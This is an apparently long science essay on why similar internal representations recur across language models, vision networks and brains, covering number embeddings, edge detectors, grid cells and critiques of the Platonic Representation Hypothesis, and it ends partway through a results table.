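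The difference comes from how the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, divides long numbers. To add 4,620 and 3,580, the model has to produce the token 8 and then the token 200. The last three digits of the sum are 620 + 580 minus 1,000, so the model must treat 999 and 0 as neighbours, as on a clock face. This favours patterns whose periods divide 1,000, including 2, 5 and 10. In the three-digit problems no sum exceeds 999, so an ordinary number line would be enough.

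Another test used six-digit problems and changed only the tokenizer. The features appeared when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens, so they depended on a choice that engineers make. But a vocabulary with up to a million number tokens gives the model few examples of each, which may partly explain why the features didn't appear there.

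### Agreement between model families

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2026) make a more sweeping claim in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, describing number representations as almost perfectly universal and "broadly interchangeable". They compared the embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families by checking whether the same pairs of tokens were similar in two models. The embeddings always agreed more on number tokens than on a random sample of tokens, though some models, especially in the Phi family, matched the others less well.

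The eight models also had the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings. Štefánik and colleagues chose 63 because it was the length of the longest list that all the models shared, which makes the match less striking. Beyond a length of about 250, the models' lists matched better for random tokens than for numbers.

The word "interchangeable" applies mainly to layers of the same model. The researchers trained classifiers that use sine waves to recover a number's exact value from one layer. These classifiers usually worked on the model's other layers, except the first and last, but the researchers did not try them on other models.

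The two studies hardly conflict, since Fu and colleagues also found that well-trained models represent numbers similarly. In eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, kappa was at least 98 for 2, 5 and 10. Štefánik and colleagues studied only transformers trained mainly on English, so their sample included nothing like the LSTM. They suggest that a close match between models could result from the architecture and the optimization process. The experiments with altered text show that this explanation is incomplete, since the same transformer lost the feature when the numbers in the text were made random.

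OLMo 2 32B is an exception. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found that it shows little of the wave pattern, yet it got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A model can evidently be good at arithmetic without the usual pattern in its embeddings. The later study did not include OLMo 2 32B because hardware limits ruled out models above 30 billion parameters.

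### Which explanation fits

The spikes are more like the pink of flamingos and salmon, which both get their colour from pigments in their food, than the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates. An eye solves a problem, while the spikes are a by-product of learning how common each number is, which helps a model predict text. They look like an excellent case of strict convergence because they occur in systems with very little in common. The data explain why they recur, though not in the way Conway Morris had in mind, since almost any method that keeps track of frequencies will reproduce them.

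The ability to sort numbers by remainder is a better candidate for his explanation, because two very different kinds of training, on general text and on long addition, both produce it. It may also be useful. When Fu and colleagues trained two of their models further on addition, the one that had learned from unaltered text improved much faster than the one that had seen random numbers. But the second model had also missed everything else about numbers, so the comparison does not show how much this ability alone helped.

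Gould's explanation also accounts for part of the result, because the same text produced the feature in a transformer but not in a plain LSTM. The feature required both a suitable architecture and the regularity in the text. The optimizer mostly affected how clear the feature was, except in three-digit addition, where the task constrained the solution so little that the optimizer and chance determined what the model learned.

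### What period 10 is evidence of

Ten matters because of how people count, not because arithmetic makes it special. Every whole number has a remainder after division by 7, just as it does after division by 10. Comrie's *Numeral Bases* classes 125 of 196 languages as decimal. Another 42 count in twenties at least up to 99, and Ekari, a language of New Guinea, uses base 60. The usual explanation for the decimal system, which Woodin and colleagues mention, is that people have ten fingers.

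When Fu and colleagues trained models on addition in base 15, the embeddings sorted numbers by their remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. Base 16 produced no such features. They attribute the difference to 10 and 15 being products of two different primes, whereas 16 is a power of 2, so the model can't split addition in base 16 into smaller independent problems. One base without these features is not enough to establish this. Bases 9 and 12 would be a good further test, because 12 is 3 × 4 and allows such a split, but 9 does not.

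Period 10 is therefore evidence of the human habit of counting in tens. It is not evidence that ten is special in arithmetic, however many models trained on human text share it. Once people have chosen ten, arithmetic explains why the features are useful. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added, and because 10 is 2 × 5, a number's remainders after division by 2 and 5 determine its last digit.

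The numbers in a text depend on which quantities people mention and how they write them. Researchers could separate these influences by rewriting every numeral in the training text in base eight, which, unlike replacing numerals at random, would keep the sentences true. If the models' representations of numbers still had a period of 10, it would come from people's preference for certain quantities, while a new period of 8 would come from the notation.

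Digits also matter deeper inside the models. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained classifiers to recover all the digits of a number from the inner layers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The classifiers succeeded about 91% of the time in base 10, but usually no more than 20% in other bases. Mistral has a token for each digit and Llama has tokens for whole three-digit numbers, so the tokenizer is probably not the main cause. The models' mistakes are also consistent with digit representations. If the right answer is 833, a model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831, even though 831 is closer.

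Levy and Geva then changed Llama's internal representation of one digit by five and let the model continue. Llama produced exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time and came close about half the time, so it uses the digit features, but probably not only those. Representing the digits of the inputs doesn't guarantee a correct sum. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports on a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic. A classifier could read the last digits of the two inputs from the model with 87% and 98% accuracy, but the last digit of their sum with only 12.7%, where guessing gives about 10%.

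Periodic patterns in text can also reflect natural cycles such as the seasons, even though the division of the year into twelve months is a convention. In many language models the embeddings of the months form a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this circle from the fact that how often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them. In word embeddings the circle survived even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the frequency of many other words also varies with the time of year. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory and use it to explain why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere.

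Some number features depend less on the decimal system. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could recover a number's logarithm from Mistral 7B almost perfectly, in both ordinary and scientific notation. On numbers from real scientific papers, it explained only about half of the variation. A number's size is the same in every base, so this feature is more likely than decimal features to represent quantity itself. But models also mix information about quantity with information about digits. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) found that models' judgements of how similar two numbers are depend on both their sizes and how many digits differ.

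DeepSeek-V3, the largest model that Fu and colleagues tested, shows the clearest sign of representing more than a number's final digits. It reached a kappa of 84.4 for remainders after division by 7, while GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B were at chance. A number's last digit is almost no help in finding that remainder. If other large models trained on different text had the same feature, their agreement would be better evidence of knowledge of arithmetic than all the agreement on features based on ten.

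## Features shared by brains and artificial networks

Language models from different developers learn from much the same human text, and nearly all of them learn by gradient descent. Brains have much less in common with these models. Their cells signal mostly in brief electrical pulses and run on a limited supply of energy. A connection between two brain cells seems to change mainly in response to nearby activity, not to an error calculated for the whole network. Evolution also determines much of a brain's wiring before the brain learns anything. If a brain and an artificial network have the same feature, shared machinery is therefore a less likely explanation than it would be for two transformers.

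Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, find the agreement surprising for this reason, but they also describe a more ordinary explanation, which is that brains and networks process similar images, solve similar tasks and may have similar architectures. If similar architectures cause the match, it is much weaker evidence about the world.

Neuroscientists know what many brain cells respond to, but often not why the response is useful. Simony, Grossman and Malach (2024), in *Brain-machine convergent evolution*, argue that artificial networks can help because they are so unlike brains. If two such different systems both come to respond selectively to the same thing, doing so probably helps with a task they share. The lack of realism that is usually seen as a reason artificial networks can't explain brains is therefore an advantage here.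 If a network had realistic cells and wiring, those might be why it developed the feature, so a match would be weaker evidence about the task.

Malach's group used the same reasoning in an earlier study, which compared brain activity in people looking at faces with a face-recognition network of some two dozen layers. According to the Weizmann Institute, the researchers expected that if the brain's way of coding faces was critical for recognising them, the network would have it too. They found a similar arrangement of faces in the network's middle layers and described this as convergent evolution. But the match might also have appeared because almost any network arranges faces this way, whatever its task. To find out what a feature is for, researchers also need networks that were trained on other tasks and lack it.

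### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, explain such matches by the difficulty of the task. They call task A harder than task B if every system that solves A can also solve B. Very different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer networks can sort photographs into a thousand categories, so any two that can are more likely to be alike. They call this the contravariance principle, because the set of solutions shrinks as the difficulty grows.

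Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology, but applying it to brains requires further premises. The network's task must resemble one that evolution selected brains to perform, and it must be hard enough to rule out most alternative solutions. The network's architecture must be capable of something like the brain's solution, and that solution must not be an accident of history. Cao and Yamins concede that a task might have several good solutions of which only one evolved. Many species might then share that solution by descent, making it look necessary, but a network trained on the task could easily find another.

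Having fewer solutions also doesn't guarantee that they are more alike. Suppose solutions lie on a scale from 1 to 10, and an easy task accepts all ten. Two solvers picked at random then differ by 3.3 on average. If a harder task accepts only 1 and 10, the average difference rises to 4.5.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, try to close this gap with theorems about layered networks. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, turns the activations of one into those of the other. The layers are strongly aligned if individual neurons match, apart from their scale. The first theorem says that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, the neurons that the task really uses in the earlier layer must match one by one. The share of matching neurons is at least

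m / d,

where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the smallest number with a useful nonlinear effect that any network of that design needs for the task. If a layer has 100 neurons and the task needs at least 60, at least 60% must match.

This is because a linear map cannot remove or move a bend. Suppose one network has neurons for brightness and redness, and another has neurons for their sum and difference. The two pairs are weakly aligned until both networks set negative values to zero. The first network's outputs then bend where brightness or redness crosses zero, while the second's bend where the sum or difference crosses zero. If later weights use these bends, the next layers can't be weakly aligned.

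A second theorem assumes only that two networks are weakly aligned at the final layer. If neither has redundant neurons, the alignment extends back through the earlier layers, with exceptions so rare that randomly chosen weights would practically never produce one. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks.

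That conclusion goes well beyond what anyone has measured. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the need to save energy keeps brains free of redundancy. They leave both this and the possibility that training favours the exceptional weights for future work to test. The theorems also assume that both systems are layered networks whose neurons follow the same simple rule, so they describe something closer to parallelism than to strict convergence. People and image classifiers make different mistakes, so their final layers match only roughly.

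The theory makes a testable prediction about artificial networks. Kapoor and colleagues found no common neuron axes in separate runs of a vision transformer. Yamins and Nayebi attribute this to the study having examined the running total that each layer adds to. They predict matching axes inside the components that compute the additions.

### Better models and brain scans

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest comparisons so far. The researchers used fMRI recordings, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, from four people who had looked at thousands of photographs. They gave the same photographs to 594 vision models and a caption of each one to 36 language models. They then compared each layer of each model with each of 180 brain regions, scoring how far the two treated the same pictures as similar. Including variations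 in how they calculated the score, they made 60 million measurements.

Models that performed better at their own tasks were more similar to the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. But larger models tend to perform better, and Shen and colleagues report in a later summary that the correlations fall to 0.54 and 0.31 after controlling for model size.

The 630 models also amount to far fewer than 630 independent cases. For example, the language models include Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it that another group trained further, and many of the vision models are variants of a few designs. Shen and colleagues calculate their extremely small p-values as if each model were a separate case, like a biologist counting twenty related species of bear as twenty separate cases.

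When Shen and colleagues grouped the models by their pattern of alignment across the brain, the groups divided mainly by architecture. But in The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?*, Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind says that data and training affect representations much more than architecture does, provided the architecture is decent. The two views may be compatible, because most public vision models learn from ImageNet or similar collections, so differences in data could have had little effect in this sample.

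The alignment appeared early in training. In the vision models that Shen and colleagues followed, it reached about 85% of its maximum after a fifth of the training, while accuracy rose more gradually. In the Pythia language models, it levelled off after about a tenth of the training. Shen and colleagues also ran Granger tests, which check whether adding the past values of one measurement improves a prediction of a second measurement based on the second's own past values. Alignment helped predict performance in nine of ten tests, and performance helped predict alignment in three.

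In 2025, *Alignment between Brains and AI* suggested that brain-like representations might be a necessary step towards high performance. Its later conference abstract calls them only an "early-emerging correlate of learning". The later wording is safer because a Granger test cannot rule out a common cause. Networks may learn the basic statistics of images first, become more brain-like as a result, and need the same statistics for everything they learn later. Kapoor and colleagues found that agreement between networks develops mostly in the first epoch, which fits this explanation.

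In the language results, the people in the scanner saw photographs while the models received only captions, so the match presumably concerns what the scenes contain. But people wrote both the captions and the text the models learned from, so a language model may resemble a brain partly because it learned from what other brains produced.

### Edge detectors

In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges and bars at particular angles. The first layers of image classifiers contain very similar detectors. Two simple explanations are that the structure of images leads to these detectors or that convolution does.

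Bruno Olshausen and David Field supplied strong evidence for the first explanation in 1996, with a method that had no convolution, no layers and no labels. They cut small patches from photographs of nature and looked for a set of patterns φ that could rebuild any patch I as a weighted sum, with only a few large weights a. One version of their method minimises

Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ |aᵢ|,

where the first part is the error in the rebuilt patch, summed over its pixels, and the second is a penalty on using many patterns. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. This is called a sparse code. The patterns that came out were small, striped and tilted at various angles, much like those that cells in the visual cortex prefer.

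Edges suit a sparse code because most small patches of a photograph are fairly smooth or contain one or two edges. A detector for an edge at one place and angle is therefore inactive most of the time, and a few active detectors can describe a patch that would otherwise take hundreds of pixel values. The penalty matters because standard methods that only minimise the error find patterns spread across the whole patch. A sparse code might also suit a brain because electrical pulses use energy.

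Convolution forces the first-layer detectors in image classifiers to be small. In AlexNet, each first-layer filter covers only 11 by 11 pixels. But each filter has 363 weights, one for each colour at each pixel, and convolution doesn't fix any of their values, so the stripes and their angles have to come from training.

Even the small size of the filters can come from the data. In 2022, Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt trained networks in which every neuron connected to every input. The neurons developed small, local filters when the inputs contained sharp edges, but not when the inputs had the same correlations between pairs of points but no sharp edges.

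Brains also seem to acquire edge detectors differently from artificial networks. Hubel and Wiesel found cells tuned to particular angles in very young kittens that had never seen patterns, so some of the tuning develops without experience of images. Evolution probably shaped that process, whereas a classifier starts with random filters and learns entirely from photographs. Edge detectors are a good case of strict convergence because they are fairly specific, they arise in very different ways, and the statistics of images explain why they are useful.

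Edge detectors emerge both in sparse codes trained only to reconstruct image patches and in classifiers trained to name objects, so finding them in the brain doesn't show which task the visual cortex evolved to perform.

### Grid cells

An animal can keep track of where it is in the dark by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration. In 2005, researchers in Norway discovered cells in the rat brain, called grid cells, that seem to help with this. Each grid cell becomes active at many places, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Grid cells come in groups called modules, and all the cells in a module have the same pattern, shifted by different amounts.

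Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why this arrangement is useful. When the animal takes a step north, activity in a module moves from one cell to the cell whose pattern lies one step further north. This holds wherever the animal is, so the same wiring works everywhere. A single module cannot distinguish places where its pattern repeats, but several modules with different spacings can together.

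In 2018, two groups reported that artificial networks develop units resembling the brain's grid cells when they learn to track position. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) describes a network that receives a series of movements and outputs its current coordinates. Many of its grids were square rather than hexagonal. A team from DeepMind and University College London reported hexagonal grids in a larger system. Team member Caswell Barry told Quanta Magazine (2018) that they had looked for a network "with an appropriate task so that it would actually develop grid cells". Dorrell and Whittington note a later concern that these units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

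In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how often grid-like units appear by training more than 11,000 networks on path integration. They varied the architecture, the activation function, the form of the output and other settings. Nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about a tenth of those had even one grid-like unit. In most of the networks that did, the grid-like units depended on what the researchers had trained the network to output.

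Instead of coordinates, a network can output the activity of simulated place cells, which in real brains are mostly active around one location. The obvious choice is a smooth bump of activity that fades with distance. The networks with good grids used a bump surrounded by a ring of negative activity. At distance r from the centre, a typical version is

e^(−r²/2σ²) − ½e^(−r²/4σ²),

where σ is the width of the bump.

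This choice makes a grid almost inevitable. A plain bump consists mostly of long waves, with no preferred length. Subtracting the wider bump cancels the longest waves, leaving those about 5.3σ long as the strongest. A network that can represent only a few waves does best with these. If its activity cannot be negative, hexagons have an advantage over squares, because three waves at 60 degrees to each other add up to peaks of 3 and troughs of only −1.5, while two waves at right angles have peaks of 2 and troughs of −2. A hexagonal grid made from waves of this length repeats about every 6.2σ, so the choice of σ largely determines the grid's spacing.

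Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had worked out much of this theory, replied that the new results confirmed it, because hexagonal grids had appeared where the theory predicted them and not where it ruled them out. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that grids which depend on a specially chosen output are a post-hoc result. The two sides largely agree about which networks produce grids, but disagree about whether the required settings are a discovery about the brain or a way of building the grids into the model.

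Dorrell and Whittington say the brain could have the precise settings required, so they do not consider this requirement fatal. They are more concerned that a plain bump fits real place cells better than one with a negative ring. They also point out that, without path integration, this kind of output gives two groups of hexagonal grids tilted 30 degrees from each other, which nobody has observed in animals. Training the network to path-integrate as well aligns the grids, so the task explains part of the pattern.

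Newer models do not need the special output. Some instead require equal steps through space to produce equal changes in the network's activity, at least over short distances. *Hexagons all the way down* reports that adding this requirement has greatly improved the grids, and that every unit in one such model was grid-like. Schaeffer's own group later obtained several modules by combining this requirement with path integration, limits on activity, and a requirement that different places have different codes.

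Chance still matters in some models. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, ten training runs produced an average of 30 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19, while the number of place-like units stayed close to 299. The researchers think their strict definition of a grid-like unit may explain some of the variation in the number of grid-like units.

Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid patterns result from path integration, an accurate code for position, and biological limits such as low, non-negative activity. In an assessment published with their review, the editors warn that the support for path integration is less definitive than Dorrell and Whittington sometimes suggest. Simony and colleagues proposed a different function, compression, and compared grid cells to the basic wave patterns used to rebuild a picture from a JPEG file. But Dorrell and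 Whittington argue that grids are not the most efficient code for position, because all the cells in a module fail to distinguish the same places. That makes little sense for compression alone, but it makes path integration easy.

Some standard networks also develop hexagonal grids that resemble the brain's but play a different role. Removing a type of receptor from the relevant part of the mouse brain disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells, and the mice became worse at path integration. These networks, however, can path-integrate without their grid units. Other units, which respond in parallel bands, perform the path integration, and the grids seem to arise from them because the training rewards grids.

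Researchers have found grid cells in rats, mice and bats, but these are all mammals and may have inherited the cells from a common ancestor. The presence of grid cells in several species therefore does not settle whether navigation requires them.

### How independent the comparison is

The basic design of convolutional networks comes from the visual cortex. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network modelled on Hubel and Wiesel's account of that region, and later image classifiers kept the repeated local filters. Daniel Bear, then a researcher in Yamins's group, says in Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *AI may help researchers unlock the deepest mysteries of the brain* that the match between such networks and the brain is "not entirely a coincidence, because one directly inspired the other".

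Early layers of an image classifier usually match early visual areas in the brain best, and later layers match later areas. Some of this would follow from the design alone, since each layer combines information from a wider part of the image than the one before. Yamins and Nayebi note that networks with random filters predict brain activity well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones.

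The design can't explain all of the similarity, however. Engineers developed transformers to translate text and didn't copy the visual cortex, yet Shen and colleagues found that vision transformers matched the brain slightly better than convolutional networks of the same accuracy. Cao and Yamins also point out that the best models of the visual cortex came from engineers who wanted to win image-recognition contests and knew little about neuroscience.

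The method of comparison can also make a match look closer than it is. Researchers often predict each recorded brain cell's activity from a weighted sum of the activity of a network's units. With 1,000 units and 500 pictures, some weighted sum will almost always fit perfectly, so they have to test the predictions on new pictures. Even then, a network with all the brain's features and thousands of unrelated ones could score as well as a perfect copy, because the weighted sum can ignore the extra features.

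In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose comparing networks with brains using the strictest kind of mapping that still predicts one animal's brain activity from another's as accurately as possible. They use this kind of mapping both from network to brain and from brain to network, so network features unrelated to the brain's activity count against the network.

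The first tests mapped between copies of an AlexNet-like network trained from different random starts. Pairing single neurons was too strict and often failed to recognise the same layer in two copies. Using a seven-layer network as the mapping was so flexible that it blurred the differences between layers. A linear map that took the activation function into account worked best.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, set a similar standard, that a model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. The difficulty of meeting this standard depends on the measurements. Shen and colleagues report that in 88% of brain regions, the best language models score as high as the noise in the scans allows. These models were given only captions of the pictures, so the scans and the score are probably too coarse to reveal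 many of the differences between the models and brains.

Researchers' prior knowledge of the brain is harder to correct for. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Ila Fiete, one of Schaeffer's co-authors, says that most networks solve path integration without grid cells once the special requirements on the output are relaxed. Researchers who had never heard of grid cells would probably not have chosen those requirements. This problem does not arise when researchers find a feature in networks before they find it in brains.

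At least one feature may be shared by brains and artificial networks. In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported artificial neurons that detect fine detail beside smooth texture. In 2023, Zhiwei Ding, Andreas Tolias and colleagues reported cells in the visual cortex of mice that prefer patterns with two different halves, often one finer than the other, and suggested that these cells help to find the boundaries of objects. The researchers designed the patterns using an artificial network fitted to the mouse cells, so the comparison was not completely independent, but they then showed the patterns to the mice and confirmed that the cells responded.

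## The claim that networks converge on one model of reality

Edge detectors probably recur in brains and artificial networks because pictures contain edges. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of explanation to capable networks in general. Huh and colleagues propose that such networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they have different architectures and training objectives, or one learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and Huh and colleagues think that networks are learning to represent the world that produces them.

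This claim is the closest counterpart in machine learning to Conway Morris's view of evolution, since both explain repetition by a shortage of good solutions. But it is stronger. Conway Morris expected animals that take up swimming to evolve similar bodies, but he did not expect swimmers and burrowers to end up alike. Huh and colleagues expect all systems that perform well on many tasks to share a single representation, as if they all lived in the same niche. They exempt specialised systems, such as those that predict protein structures or keep a car in its lane.

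### Counting shared neighbours

A vision model can't read a caption and a language model can't see a picture, so Huh and colleagues compared them on pictures from Wikipedia paired with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly. The score is the average share of these neighbours that match:

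overlap = (1/n) Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

where n is the number of pairs, k is the number of neighbours, and A(i) and B(i) are the neighbours of pair i in the two models. If a picture of a lighthouse and its caption have two of their ten neighbours in common, that pair scores 0.2. With 1,024 pairs, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average.

Huh and colleagues first used this measure on 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. Models that did well on more tasks from a standard set had representations more similar to one another, while the representations of weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models and found that the better a language model predicted text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. Language models that shared more neighbours with a vision model also did better on tests of common sense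 and mathematics.

Even the best-matched models scored only about 0.16, which means they shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. The vision models that matched best were CLIP models, which learn from pictures and their captions together, so they are not an independent case of convergence.

A match between a vision model and a language model is still better evidence than a match between two vision models, because a photograph of a lighthouse looks nothing like the word "lighthouse". But people took the photographs and wrote the text, so the shared neighbours could reflect people's categories as well as the world itself.

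Human descriptions matter less in the case of colour. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in small photographs, and separately by how language models represent the words for them. Both arrangements roughly matched how similar people judge the colours to be. No one had to name the colours in the photographs, although the cameras recorded three bands of light chosen to suit the human eye.

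### The world and the learner

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is that networks perform a growing number of tasks, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle. The second is capacity. A larger network can compute more functions, so it is more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one. The third is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions. Huh and colleagues expect this bias to be stronger in larger networks.

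Of the three proposed causes of convergence, only the number of tasks concerns the world, and only to the extent that the tasks do. Predicting web text, for example, is partly about what people write. Capacity and simplicity bias are properties of the learner. Capacity leads to agreement only if there is a single best representation, because larger networks could otherwise arrive at any of several equally good ones. Simplicity bias could lead them all to the same one, but their agreement would then reflect a shared bias, unless the world is simple in the same way. Huh and colleagues suggest that it may be, since the basic laws of physics seem to be simple.

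They also describe an idealised world in which convergence is certain. The world is a series of separate events, and each kind of sensor records every event in its own one-to-one code. The learner has to distinguish observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. The best representation for this task gives two observations a and b the similarity

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

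where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. If thunder and lightning occur together 20 times as often as they would by chance, the first term is log 20, or about 3. A one-to-one code does not change how often events occur together, so a learner with a camera and a learner with a microphone would arrive at the same similarities.

Real observations do not correspond one-to-one with the world they record. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and a photograph cannot convey an abstract idea such as a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the amount of information two sources share limits how closely their representations can match. In a small test, longer captions increased the overlap between the representations of vision and language models.

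The argument also depends on the learners having the same kind of objective. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Plato to Aristotle* that, in a similar idealised world, two learners with different objectives come to agree on how distances rank by length, but not on the distances themselves, which also depend on the objective.

### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that common similarity scores tend to rise with the size of the networks, even if the networks have nothing in common. One such score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarity of every pair of inputs in one network with the similarity of the same pair in the other, so it covers the whole arrangement of inputs and not only nearest neighbours. Two sets of random activations have a CKA above zero, and the excess grows with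 the ratio of neurons to inputs.

Another problem is that deeper models can score higher by chance. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and the best of 768 chance results is likely to be higher than the best of 100.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures. They repeated the whole comparison on many such shuffles, including the search for the best layers, and found the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. A raw score s then becomes

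(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.17 if it is 0.4.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Other measures of the whole arrangement also no longer showed a trend with capability, but neighbour overlap kept a correlation of about 0.85. As capability rose, the models agreed more on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were.

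Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that agreed on the whole arrangement would also agree on neighbours. The reverse does not follow, since two people could agree on which towns are close together and still draw very different maps of the country.

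Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, explain how this could happen if networks do share something real. They assume that each object has a few attributes, such as being striped or being an animal, and that every network represents the object roughly as a weighted sum of directions for those attributes. Objects that share many attributes will then be neighbours in every good network. Longer distances can still differ, because networks may weight the attributes differently.

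Their experiments partly support this. Sparse features extracted from vision and language models often matched better than the raw activations. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more on common words, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from a shortage of examples. Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar pattern across training runs of one model. But these experiments do not show whether the shared attributes come from the world or from the categories people use to describe it.

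### Finer distinctions

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a lighthouse might be a church tower because the set contains no other lighthouse. A vision model and a language model could both match the lighthouse to the tower without representing lighthouses in the same way. In a set of millions, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another lighthouse photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same stretch of coast.

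In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by searching for neighbours in collections of up to 15 million pictures and captions. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 in the small collection to 0.008 in the largest. That is still thousands of times the chance level, but the two models' neighbours almost never matched. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall was not just an effect of having more candidates.

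When Koepke and colleagues defined the neighbourhood as the nearest 1% of items, the overlap between pictures and text stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it measured the same coarse agreement.

A lack of detail in the captions could explain some of this. Koepke and colleagues therefore gave the language models computer-written captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length but stopped rising at between 100 and 250 words. It was then only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models, by a measure that ranks all the distances between pictures. By CKA, which gives more weight to broad differences, it was 83% to 92%.

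They also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, to see whether the original trend had continued. On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the newer models were more capable but matched the vision model less well than the earlier trend predicted. On benchmarks closer to text prediction, the trend partly continued. All of these comparisons used vision models from one family, so the choice of vision models may have limited the match.

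### What the scores leave open

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that Gröger's group changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole arrangement and depends on exact distances. The paper therefore introduces a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores exact distances. It counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items.

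This overlap also rose with model size after correction for chance. You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. Under a rule that counted a shared link at about two fifths of its full value if its relative length differed by 10%, neighbour overlap fell to 39% of its previous value and tree overlap to 35%. Any stricter rule would lower the scores, but the trend with model size also flattened as the rule became stricter. They conclude that networks converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

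In October, Shi and colleagues examined all these studies together and found a weakness in the tree measure. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats the local measure. The other links matched more often than chance would predict, but their overlap showed no clear trend with size.

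They also found that the correction for chance can itself remove a trend. The chance level of CKA depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses. If larger models have a layer with an especially high chance level, that layer raises the threshold for the whole comparison, even if the best real match is elsewhere. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models, using the best pair of layers:

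| Model family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

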